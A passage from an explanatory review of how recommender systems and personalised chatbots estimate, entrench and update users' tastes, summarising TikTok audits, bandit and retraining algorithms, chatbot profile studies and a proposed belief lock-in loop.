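The closest thing to a measurement comes from *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok's mobile app by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026). They created automated accounts and assigned each an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

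The researchers then copied the accounts by sending TikTok's servers the same viewing history from new accounts. In a test of this method, TikTok gave the copies about as many videos on the topic as the original. The researchers could then treat several accounts with the same history differently and compare the results.

In one experiment, 30.5% of the next 200 videos were about cooking when the account kept watching cooking videos. The share was 16% when the account skipped them and 4.75% when it marked them as "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no interest in cooking. The "Not Interested" option works well, but users have to press and hold on a video or open the "Share" menu to find it.

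In the main experiment, the accounts rejected their topic for 200 videos. Some then began watching it again, while copies with the same history kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if, over the next 200 videos, the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its copy did.

| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share without showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
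|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A feed can therefore fill up with an old topic again within 200 videos, about half the number in a typical user's daily feed on the Chinese platform that ran the sleep campaign. TikTok clearly updates its estimates of users' interests all the time, so what people watch after a reset may matter more than the reset.

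The experiment doesn't show that TikTok retained the old interest. The accounts that relapsed had started watching the topic again, so the recommender may have learned the interest a second time. To test for retention, the researchers would have needed a new account that started watching the topic at the same moment. If the old accounts' feeds filled with the topic faster than the new account's, that would be evidence that TikTok had retained the interest.

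The lower number of relapses after "Not Interested" helps people who want to avoid a topic, but it may be less helpful to those who later change their minds. An account that gets only a few cooking videos has few chances to watch one and show renewed interest, so a firm rejection can become entrenched, much as a mistaken segment can.

Unlike these accounts, real users like and share videos, follow people and have several interests, and they may replace an unwanted topic with a new one. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would see the same rates.

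### How much TikTok explores, and how long audits stay true

How easily someone leaves an old interest behind also depends on how much else the feed contains. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) studied the histories of 347 users who had requested their records from TikTok and donated them. They classed a video as exploiting a known interest if it had a visible link to the user's earlier activity, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked. By this measure, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos exploited known interests.

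The other 50% to 70% counted as exploration, a category that included every video without a link the researchers could detect. That much exploration would give most users plenty of chances to show a new interest, but some of these videos may have appeared because similar users enjoyed them or because they were popular with everyone. A video can also share a common hashtag with an earlier one by chance. The figures therefore give a rough idea of how mixed the feed was, not of how often TikTok deliberately tested its estimates.

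They may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports tests from January and February 2025 that repeated parts of this study and of an earlier audit. The earlier studies had found that following and liking influenced the feed most, but in the new tests watching did. Some conclusions changed completely when the researchers used a different measure or slightly altered how the automated accounts behaved.

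Part of the difference may come from the tests. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data from TikTok, they found signs that the recommender had ignored some of the likes and follows. The follow button on the website didn't seem to work even for ordinary accounts. Researchers auditing a reset button could likewise mistake TikTok's treatment of automated accounts for an effect of the button.

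The tools for such an audit already exist. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to read the next 200 videos in an account's feed without telling TikTok whether anyone had watched them. Researchers could make several copies of an account with a strong interest in cooking, refresh some of them, and compare all the copies' feeds with those of new accounts at intervals. If cooking videos returned to the refreshed feeds although nobody had watched any videos since the refresh, Romano would be right that TikTok goes back to old interests on its own. Researchers would have to repeat the test regularly because the recommender keeps changing.

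## Algorithms that decide when to re-estimate users

Chrome recalculated people's advertising labels every week whether or not anything had changed, and a reset button works only when someone presses it. An algorithm could instead use each person's reactions to decide when to measure their tastes again. Of three published proposals for doing this, DyClu tests whether new reactions still fit the user's model, a 2021 method regroups everyone in regular batches, and UPF predicts whether a new model would be worth building.

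All three did well in experiments. But those experiments gave the algorithms varied data, and a user in an entrenched segment doesn't.

### Ways to forget old data

Much of this research treats recommendation as a *bandit problem*, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the reward only for that option. The algorithm's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

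When a user's tastes change, old rewards become misleading. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways for an algorithm to forget them. The algorithm can give more weight to recent rewards, erase its records on a fixed schedule, or erase them when a statistical test detects a change. The first two work well only if the designer knows roughly how often tastes change. Some methods that use a test don't require this knowledge, but the test has to work in practice. The paper notes that the test in MASTER, a general-purpose method, fails to trigger in runs shorter than 143 billion rounds, which would take a user watching 400 videos a day about a million years.

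### DyClu: one test for changed tastes and similar users

Li, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Unifying Clustered and Non-stationary Bandits*, point out that detecting a change in one user and finding similar users are the same statistical problem. Both require deciding whether two sets of reactions could come from the same tastes. Their algorithm, DyClu (Dynamic Clustering of Bandits), uses one test for both.

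The algorithm describes each video by a list of features and each user's taste by a list of weights, θ. The expected reward is the sum of the features multiplied by the weights. To compare two sets of reactions, DyClu estimates θ₁ from one set, θ₂ from the other and θ₁₂ from both together. It then calculates

*s* = (‖*X*₁(θ₁ − θ₁₂)‖² + ‖*X*₂(θ₂ − θ₁₂)‖²) / σ²,

where *X*₁ and *X*₂ contain the features of the videos in each set and σ² is the variance of the random noise. A large *s* means that no single taste explains both sets well.

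For each user, DyClu goes through these steps:

1. It shows the video with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, based on the pooled data of similar users.
2. It tests the new reaction against the user's own model. If the reaction fits, DyClu adds it to the record. If not, DyClu leaves it out.
3. It calculates the share of misfits among the user's latest reactions. If the share is higher than chance would explain, DyClu retires the model and starts an empty one.
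4. It compares the user's model with every other model, including retired ones, and pools the data of those that pass the test.

Suppose 5% of reactions fail the test by chance, DyClu checks the last 50 reactions, and the designer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The limit is then 5% + √(ln 20 / 100), or about 22%, so 12 failures out of 50 would trigger a new model. The new model starts empty and therefore passes the test against every other model, so the user briefly gets recommendations based on everyone's data. DyClu keeps retired models so that it can reuse the earlier data when people return to an old taste.

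The guarantee depends on three assumptions. A change in taste must noticeably affect reactions to some minimum share of videos, different tastes must be at least a certain distance apart, and the videos on offer must vary in every direction that tastes can. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of time, plus a fixed amount for each new period in a user's tastes.

The table shows the regret in simulations with 100 users, ten distinct tastes and 2,500 rounds per user.

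| How long each taste lasted | DyClu | dLinUCB: detects changes only | CLUB: groups users only | LinUCB: does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–400 rounds | 3,025 | 10,831 | 39,436 | 39,249 |
| 800–1,000 rounds | 1,139 | 3,265 | 34,441 | 34,385 |
| 1,200–1,400 rounds | 778 | 2,144 | 24,980 | 24,769 |

Grouping users without detecting changes didn't help. Detecting changes alone removed most of the regret, and doing both removed about two-thirds of what was left. An ideal algorithm that was always given the taste that applied had a regret of about 112. With 100 distinct tastes instead of ten, there was less to gain from grouping, and DyClu's lead over dLinUCB shrank to 23%. Another method for changing tastes, adTS, did worse than dLinUCB in all nine settings tested.

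Li, Wu and Wang also used listening records from Last.fm. They made 20 artificial users by joining the records of three real listeners end to end, and DyClu again did best, especially early on. Replacing one person with another is probably a sharper change than most people's tastes go through, so this test was easier than real use.

### Sorting everyone again in batches

*Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz, 2021) studies users who can switch groups at any time. A service can recommend each item to a person only once, so it has to learn from similar users. If someone switches unnoticed, the recommendations for their old group get worse too.

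The method divides time into batches and ignores all earlier ratings when a new batch starts. Within a batch, it works like this:

1. It shows everyone the same random test items and puts two users in the same group if they agree on enough of them.
2. Most of the time, it recommends what the user's group liked best. Occasionally it recommends a random item.
3. At random moments it repeats the test and groups the users again. It matches each new group with an old one that contains at least half of its members.
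4. If a user is now in a different group, the method stops using their ratings to make recommendations for the old group.

When the method detects that a user has switched groups, it removes them from their old group but only assigns them to the new one when the next scheduled batch starts.

The guarantee requires that users clearly like or dislike each item, that everyone likes some minimum share of items, and that members of a group agree with each other more than with outsiders. The designer must also know roughly how often people switch. If switches are rare enough, the share of good recommendations approaches what the method would achieve with fixed tastes. The number of test items required is

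2 ln(3*N*²/δ) / (Δ⁴(γ₂ − γ₁)²),

where *N* is the number of users, δ is the accepted risk of error, Δ is how far each chance of liking an item is from 50%, and γ₂ − γ₁ measures how much more alike users are within groups than between them. With 247 users and a 5% risk, the formula requires more than 480 test items even if users are perfectly consistent and the groups differ as much as possible.

The main experiment had 247 users but only ten test items, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Huleihel and colleagues used MovieLens histories to estimate how each person's balance of action and romance films changed over time. They then simulated 600 recommendations per person, with tastes changing every 100 rounds. Likes exceeded dislikes by 326 per person with batches of 100 rounds, 317 with batches of 50, 278 with batches of 200 and 137 with no restarts. With the best batch length, people therefore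 liked about 77% of the films they were shown, compared with 61% with no restarts.

Batches of 100 had an advantage because they began exactly when tastes changed. The experiment also left out steps 3 and 4, partly because detection would have been unreliable with so few users. It is therefore evidence for scheduled restarts but not for detecting switches.

Restarts helped even when users' tastes stayed the same, provided the test used few items. Huleihel and colleagues explain that without restarts a bad first grouping lasts for the whole run, whereas with restarts people get good groups in some batches and bad ones in others. This would make results more even, but it wouldn't by itself raise the average. In a later experiment, they suggest that restarts also help because a method without them can get stuck after early mistakes. That would be a form of entrenchment, which restarting would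 end.

### UPF: forecasting whether a new model is worth it

DyClu and the batch method don't count the cost of an update. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, make it part of the decision. Their method, UPF (Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster), decides when to retrain a served model, but a service could make a similar calculation for re-estimating a user. It tries to minimise

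α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods.

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. UPF takes these steps:

1. It collects the error rates of a few past models on later data.
2. It fits a simple regression that predicts a model's error rate from when the model was trained, when it is used, the time between the two and how much the data have shifted.
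3. It turns each prediction into a range of possible error rates, because a few past models give only rough forecasts.
4. It calculates the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, allowing for later retrainings. For each choice, it finds the amount that the cost will stay below with 95% probability, and it retrains if that amount is lower for retraining.

The rule therefore compares fairly bad outcomes, not averages. On five of six datasets, this worked better than comparing the middle forecasts.

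Regol and colleagues also prove that the best number of retrainings is at most *T* − √(α/*L*), where *T* is the number of periods and *L* is the largest difference in error rate between one model and the next. Suppose there are eight periods, α is 0.5 and successive models differ by at most one percentage point. The limit is then 8 − √50 ≈ 0.93, which is less than one, so the service should never retrain.

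In tests against three change detectors and three versions of an earlier cost-aware method called CARA, one of which retrains at fixed intervals, UPF had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets. The datasets included electricity prices, fake reviews and wildlife photos. CARA was slightly better on flight delays. On the electricity data, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and almost never when it was high. An ideal schedule, calculated with knowledge of all future error rates, had 5.6 retrainings at the low cost and none at the high cost.

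UPF doesn't need a precise value for α. On the one dataset where Regol and colleagues tested this, α had to be far off before total cost rose by more than 1%.

In these datasets, the correct answers don't depend on which model is in use. But for a user in a sport segment, UPF could forecast little benefit from a new model, because an untested interest in cooking doesn't add to the measured error.

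### Schedules against triggers

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that, in many cases, updating on a calendar worked better than updating in response to a change. Across the study's 3,933 runs, each method had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows accuracy on simulated data after a change, for models that stay fixed between retrainings.

| Method | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
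|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN, a statistical detector, finds a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often reacted to noise and used most of its budget before the real change, while ADWIN often missed gradual changes. Triggers did slightly better than the schedule when the data kept switching back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance.

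By contrast, Regol and colleagues found that ADWIN, at its stricter setting, had a lower total cost than CARA's fixed intervals on six of seven datasets, though mostly by small margins. The studies' different retraining rules probably explain much of the disagreement with Dasari's results. In Dasari's study, a false alarm could use up a retraining that the method needed later, whereas in Regol's it added to the cost but didn't prevent later retrainings. Triggers are therefore riskier when a service can update only a few times.

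In 54 comparisons of models that also learned a little from every new example, no method for deciding when to retrain differed from another by a practically important amount, and never retraining did as well as the rest. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise notes that with nearly continuous updates, the question becomes how much to learn from each observation rather than when to retrain.

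Dasari's models received the correct answer after every prediction, whereas a recommender that updates after every click still gets no feedback on videos it didn't show.

### How often to test one user

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) points out that updates on a fixed schedule can come too early, which wastes money and disrupts users, or too late. A simple calculation shows how to balance these risks.

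Suppose a new test of a user's tastes costs *c*, and the daily loss from an outdated estimate starts at zero after each test and grows by *g* every day. With *t* days between tests, the average daily cost is

*c*/*t* + *gt*/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when *t* = √(2*c*/*g*).

The user in the earlier example clicks on 30% of sport videos and 40% of cooking videos. In a test with 200 videos of each kind, the difference between the two click rates has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so the expected 10-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors. The service should expect 140 clicks during the test, compared with 160 if it showed only cooking videos, so *c* is 20 clicks.

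If the service shows 100 videos a day, it could lose up to 10 clicks a day by keeping a user in the wrong segment. A 1% daily chance that the user's preference has reversed would then make *g* about 0.1. The best interval is √(2 × 20/0.1) = 20 days, which loses an average of 2 clicks a day. Testing every 10 or 40 days would lose 2.5, so a rough estimate of *g* is good enough. Huleihel and colleagues recommend a batch length that also follows a square root, so batches should be half as long if people switch four times as often.

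The test reduces clicks by 20 only if the user is already in the right segment. A user in the wrong segment clicks more during the test than under normal service. If the service has been showing this user only sport, the same 400 videos would have produced 120 clicks without the test, 20 fewer than with it.

### Changes that a detector cannot see

The timing rule fails when a service estimates *g* from users' responses to the content it has served. If the service shows a user only sport and the user keeps clicking on 30% of the videos, the records contain no sign of a growing loss. The estimate of *g* is then zero, so the rule gives an infinite interval and the service never tests the user again.

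DyClu's test has the same limitation. Suppose a user's click rate stays at 30% for sport but rises from 20% to 40% for cooking. If every video is about sport, the old model still predicts the user's reactions correctly, so the test detects nothing. More sport videos would make the sport estimate more precise, but they wouldn't reveal the change. Li, Wu and Wang prove that, in general, if either set of reactions leaves out some direction of taste, there are always different tastes that the test can't tell apart.

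Detectors therefore pick up a user's loss of interest in sport much more reliably than a new interest in cooking. Ordinary bandit algorithms do keep trying options that seem worse, but less and less often. The number of tries grows roughly with the logarithm of time, so videos 10,001 to 20,000 include only about as many tries as videos 1,001 to 2,000. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) explains that this is too few to guard against a rise in the value of a neglected option. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) therefore adds regular sampling of every option, as do Huang and colleagues.

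The extra share can be small. Suppose the service shows 100 videos a day, and once a year this user's click rate on cooking rises from 20% to 40%. Before the rise, each cooking video loses a tenth of a click compared with a sport video. After it, the service loses about 10 clicks a day until it detects the change, which takes about 24 cooking videos if it waits for a gap of two standard errors. Showing one cooking video a day would lose about 275 clicks a year in total, two or three would lose about 190, and five would lose about 230. With no cooking videos, the loss could continue indefinitely, at up to 3,650 clicks a year.

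Choosing these videos at random also lets the service know how likely each one was to appear, which the correction by Schnabel and colleagues requires.

Services rarely know how often tastes change. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) removes the need to know this by reducing the extra exploration over time. In simulations, this generally led to lower regret than exploring at a constant rate.

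The rate of change can also differ between kinds of content. Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg (2026) consider catalogues in which trending items change quickly and the rest stay stable, in *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes*. Suppose ten trending items go through 100 changes while 990 others don't change. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on regret is about a fifth of one that treats all 1,000 items alike.

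### Sharing the cost among similar users

A service can divide a test among people with the same tastes. If 40 of them each see ten test videos, instead of one person seeing 400, the loss per person falls from 20 clicks to half a click. The timing rule would then let the service repeat the test about every three days. But the result describes the group as a whole and doesn't show whether any one person belongs in it.

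The mathematics of grouping makes the same distinction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Online Clustering of Bandits*, show that ordinary bandit algorithms collect too little information to identify groups reliably, so they add extra exploration. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of one of their algorithms is at most

*ud*/(γ²λ) + *d*√(*mT*).

Here *u* is the number of users, *m* the number of groups, *d* the number of features, *T* the number of rounds, γ the smallest difference between groups and λ a measure of how varied the available videos are. The second term is the reward lost while learning what each group likes. Learning about each user separately would make this term *d*√(*uT*), so with 1,000 users in ten groups, pooling makes it ten times smaller.

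The first term is the effort of finding out which group each user belongs to. It grows in proportion to the number of users and quadruples if the groups are half as far apart. Pooling makes it much easier to learn what cooking fans like, but each person still has to provide some evidence of being a cooking fan.

Real groups also contain people with somewhat different tastes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Online Clustering of Bandits with Misspecified User Models* against linking users in chains. If Anna resembles Ben and Ben resembles Carla, a method that groups all three may use Carla's clicks to serve Anna, even if the two have little in common. Their algorithm uses only the data of people who directly resemble the user. Even so, the bound on its loss includes a term that grows in proportion to time, because individual differences within a group don't disappear as data accumulate.

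### What too many moves cost

Frequent tests are useful only if each one is informative. If a test showed the cooking fan 200 cooking videos and 200 sport videos, choosing the kind that got more clicks would give the right segment about 98% of the time. With five of each, the same rule would choose sport about a quarter of the time. A service that re-assigned this user every day using the smaller test would change the segment on more than a third of days, although the user's tastes had not changed.

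The service could require stronger evidence before it moves anyone. But if it required a gap of two standard errors, even the 400-video test would leave a cooking fan in the sport segment nearly half the time. A very strict requirement would create something like the inaction zone that Luo and colleagues describe.

Restarting also discards useful data. Huang and colleagues erase the history of every option when any one changes, because they assume no prior knowledge of which changes to expect. On the loan data in Dasari's study, models that learned continuously were slightly less accurate with scheduled retraining than without it (70.2% against 71.5%), because each retraining used only a small recent sample. DyClu avoids some of this loss by keeping its retired models.

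Users who are moved to a new segment may lose a familiar feed and have to teach the service their tastes again. DyClu and the batch method measure only rewards, so they don't count this disruption unless it changes what people click on. UPF could count it against an update, but someone would first have to measure how much a sudden change of feed bothers people.

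## Chatbots that keep a profile of the user

A company can tailor a chatbot to a user by choosing which language model answers, or by adding a description of the user to the text that the same model reads for everyone. Either way, the company acts on an estimate of the person that can be wrong or go out of date. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) expected such systems before ChatGPT offered them, and warned that the systems could put people in categories and reinforce their biases.

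Later simulations suggest that picking one fixed model for each user helps little, and that telling a single model what the user likes helps more. But the simulated users' tastes never change. In a five-day trial with real people, daily use of a chatbot affected most outcomes more than the chatbot's profile of the user did. When OpenAI withdrew a popular model from ChatGPT, some users protested so strongly that the company brought it back.

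### What one fixed model per user is worth

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses votes from Arena, a website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees anonymous answers from two randomly chosen models, and then picks one, declares a tie or rejects both. The sample contains 128,317 comparisons of 105 models, collected in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025.

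Slightly simplified, the choice model that Fradkin and colleagues fitted to these votes gives each answer a score for each user:

score = style × the user's tastes + the model's general appeal − inaccuracy × the user's concern for accuracy.

Style covers thirteen features, including length, tables, emoji and links. The chance that the user picks answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

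An answer with a lead of one point, or logit, has a 73% chance of winning a vote. Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but tastes in style varied widely. For example, the average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42% of users prefer the same answer without one.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution, and collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts. They compared several policies with always serving Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. The win rates are the choice model's predictions of how often users would prefer each policy's answer to Gemini's, not counts of actual votes.

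| Policy | Answers the service sees before choosing | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model per user | None | 55% |
| A model for each user and prompt | None | 56% |
| The best answer for the average user | Ten | 54% |
| The best answer for this user | Ten | 65% |
| Gemini, with the user's tastes stated in the prompt | None | 68% |

All the policies except the third assume that the service knows the user's tastes exactly.

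The policy that won 65% of the time generates ten answers and serves the one that suits the user best, whereas a fixed assignment, which won 55%, commits to a model before any answer exists. When the service could change models with every prompt but still had to choose in advance, the win rate rose only to 56%. Most of the ten-point gap therefore came from seeing the answers before choosing. Fixing the model lowered the win rate by only about one point in this simulation, though better forecasts of how each model would answer might increase that difference.

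Much of the benefit of seeing ten answers also came from variation within a single model. A language model answers the same prompt differently each time, so some of its answers suit a given user better than others. The best of ten Gemini answers for each user won 61% of the time.

The 68% result comes from a smaller test with 100 simulated users and 100 prompts. Fradkin and colleagues turned each user's strongest tastes into at most four plain-language instructions, such as a request for concise answers or for tables, a method they call steering. On the same prompts, picking from ten models' answers won 65% of the time, so the two methods were about equally good, but steering needed only one answer per prompt.

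Links account for 42% of the steering gain. The choice model scores an answer higher for containing a link, whether or not the link works. If links were worth nothing to users, steering would win 61% of the time, and picking from ten models' answers would win 64% of the time.

The steering test also suggests how much harm a wrong profile does. An answer written for one simulated user scored 1.1 logits higher than an ordinary answer for that user, but 0.01 lower for a different user. Someone with another person's profile would therefore miss the benefit of a correct one but, on average, do about as well as with no profile. That average includes cases where the wrong profile happened to suit the user and cases where it suited them badly, and it covers only style. A chatbot that stored the wrong medical condition for a user could do much more harm than one that added unwanted tables.

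### What forty choices can teach

A real service has to learn users' tastes from their behaviour. In another simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, the service started with information only about how tastes vary in the population. In each round, it showed the user two answers, one from the model it currently estimated to be best for them and one from another model chosen at random. It then updated its estimate based on the user's choice.

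After ten rounds, the service had closed 29% of the gap between serving the average user and tailoring exactly to the individual user's tastes. After forty rounds, it had closed 58% of the gap and won 60% of the time against Gemini. When the service instead used forty past choices to pick one fixed model per user, its win rate was only 53%.

The random second answer is a form of exploration. Ordinary chatbots usually show one answer at a time, so forty conversations with them would probably give a service less information than forty of these comparisons.

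All these results also assume that tastes last. Arena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within a single sitting, so Fradkin and colleagues can't distinguish lasting differences between people from changes in one person's tastes between prompts. If half of all votes favour tables, half of the users may always like tables, or every user may like them half of the time. A profile helps only in the first case.

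The benefit of tailoring the use of tables to each user depends on how much of the variation in their value is lasting. In the fitted model, the value of a table averages 0.16 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across votes. If all of that variation comes from lasting differences between people, a service that uses tables only for those who like them gains 0.24 logits over one that uses them for everybody. If only a quarter of the variance is lasting and the rest is unpredictable, the gain falls to 0.09.

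In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, then compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with one standard scoring method and 0.04 with another. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

Some of this disagreement must be noise. These users entered an average of 59 different prompts, and the study covers 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six comparisons per person. Rankings based on so few votes would differ from the overall ranking even if everyone had identical tastes. The large gap between the two scoring methods, which used the same votes, also suggests that the individual rankings are imprecise. Ranking the models twice for each person, once from early votes and once from late ones, would better show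 how much of a person's taste lasts.

### Profiles that a system writes once

Many personalisation methods build lasting tastes into their design. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, present one that infers a user's preferences once and then reuses them:

1. One language model reads whatever the service has on the user, such as a few pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and writes a short summary of the user's preferences.
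2. Another model reads this summary together with each new prompt and writes the answer.

Chen and colleagues train the first model by rewarding it for summaries that help the second model distinguish the answers a user preferred from those the user rejected. On a set of scientific explanations for readers at five levels, the summaries averaged 53 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), compared with 3,175 for the raw examples. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the personalised responses over ordinary ones 64% of the time for these explanations, 81% for media reviews and 55% for role-play, where the examples gave little information about the user.

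The saving comes from not inferring the preferences again for every prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that preferences change, but argue that in many applications they stay consistent for long enough. As evidence, they report that writing a new summary for each prompt raised the win rate on the explanations only from 64% to 66%.

That comparison shows that one summary can serve many prompts, but it gives little evidence about how preferences change over time, because each test user has a fixed persona, such as a child or an expert. Chen and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

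For one user with the child persona, the summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions". A real student would outgrow this, but if the chatbot kept giving simple explanations, the student's follow-up questions might stay simple too. A service that updated the summary from those questions would then have little evidence that it should change.

But unlike the viewer in the sport segment, chatbot users can ask for a harder explanation in their own words, without waiting for the service to offer one. Chen and colleagues also point out that users can read and edit a plain-language summary, which they couldn't do with an embedding. As with a reset button, though, the user has to notice the problem first.

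### Five days with and without a profile

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, compared a profile written once with one that a system updates daily. In this trial by Google DeepMind, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- **No profile.** The chatbot remembered nothing from earlier days.
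- **Fixed profile.** Every day, the chatbot read the same summary of a long questionnaire that the person had filled in before the trial.
- **Memory.** The chatbot read a summary of all the person's earlier conversations, which the researchers regenerated each night.

The table shows the main effects in standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues calculated these from the variation left over after allowing for stable differences between people, so they look larger than conventional effect sizes would.

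| Outcome | Rise per session without a profile | Fixed profile compared with none, first session | Memory compared with none, first session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Self-reported depth of disclosure | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Willingness to take its advice | 0.08 | −0.41 | −0.35 |

Only the two differences in advice are statistically significant. Over the week, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither kind of profile detectably changed how fast these ratings rose. By the fifth session, closeness had risen by about 0.6 points on the questionnaire's scale, whereas the groups' averages over the week differed by at most 0.06 points. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute most of the change to repeated exposure.

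The trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day. The randomised comparison between groups is more reliable. People noticed the personalisation, rating both profile groups' chatbots as more personalised by 0.67 to 0.79 standard deviations.

The lower willingness to take advice is harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport. But in the first session, the memory group's chatbot had no memories. It differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions on how to personalise, as the paper notes, so the instructions alone could have caused the difference in that group. By the fifth session, the gap had roughly halved for the fixed-profile group. It also shrank for the memory group, but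 that change was not statistically significant.

People seemed to reveal more when the chatbot had memory. The number of pieces of personal information in their messages rose by 0.25 per session with memory and by 0.16 without a profile. Averaged over the week, the memory group shared 3.34 pieces and the group without a profile shared 3.04, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. People in the memory group did not report deeper conversations, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

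If this effect is real, users share more about themselves because the chatbot remembers them. The extra information could make the profile more accurate, but it could also make people more reluctant to switch to a service that has no profile of them.

The fixed profile had one apparent advantage. People in that group were about as comfortable asking friends and experts for advice after the trial as before it, while people in the other two groups became less comfortable asking other people. Comfort in the fixed-profile group ended 0.25 to 0.29 standard deviations higher than in the group without a profile, though the difference for friends was just short of statistical significance. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

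A five-day study is too short to show whether a fixed profile goes stale, since most people's lives change little in that time. It is also too short to show whether a mistake in a daily memory fades or becomes entrenched as each new summary builds on the last, and the researchers didn't give anyone a wrong profile to test this. They also told the chatbots to use only what people had stated and not to guess at other traits, whereas wrong guesses are the main source of error in a video service's segments.

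### The lock-in hypothesis

Over a longer period, chatbots might also change what their users believe. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn them again from users who now hold them more firmly. This loop involves one model that serves everyone, unlike the simulated chatbots that drifted apart with different political audiences. The predicted result is a population that agrees on something false and hardly changes its mind in response to new evidence.

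In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes their own observations and consults an AI, which forms its view from everyone's beliefs. Each treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from this increased confidence.

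Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The group locks in to a false belief if

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81. Each round trip from the people to the AI returns 81% of the confidence that went in, so the echo fades and the group finds the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the echo grows by 21% on every trip. New observations accumulate only at a steady rate, so the echo eventually outweighs them, and the group becomes certain of whatever error it made early on.

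Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Under their formula, however, the small ones lock in less easily. With one person and one AI, *N* − 1 is 1, so lock-in requires the product of the two weights to exceed 1. At least one of them would have to give the other's belief more weight than the other's stated confidence justifies. That could happen if a chatbot adopted whatever its user said and the user trusted it more than their own judgement.

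The paper's real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year-long record of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on another website. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random from it usually lay on distant branches. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

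Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among those who used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger evidence comes from the website's switches to new model versions. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between them. All six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after new versions arrived, but only two declines were statistically significant.

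Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. With only three dates, another change on the website at about the same time could have affected the trend. Messages may also have narrowed because people learned which tasks the chatbot does well, rather than because their beliefs narrowed.

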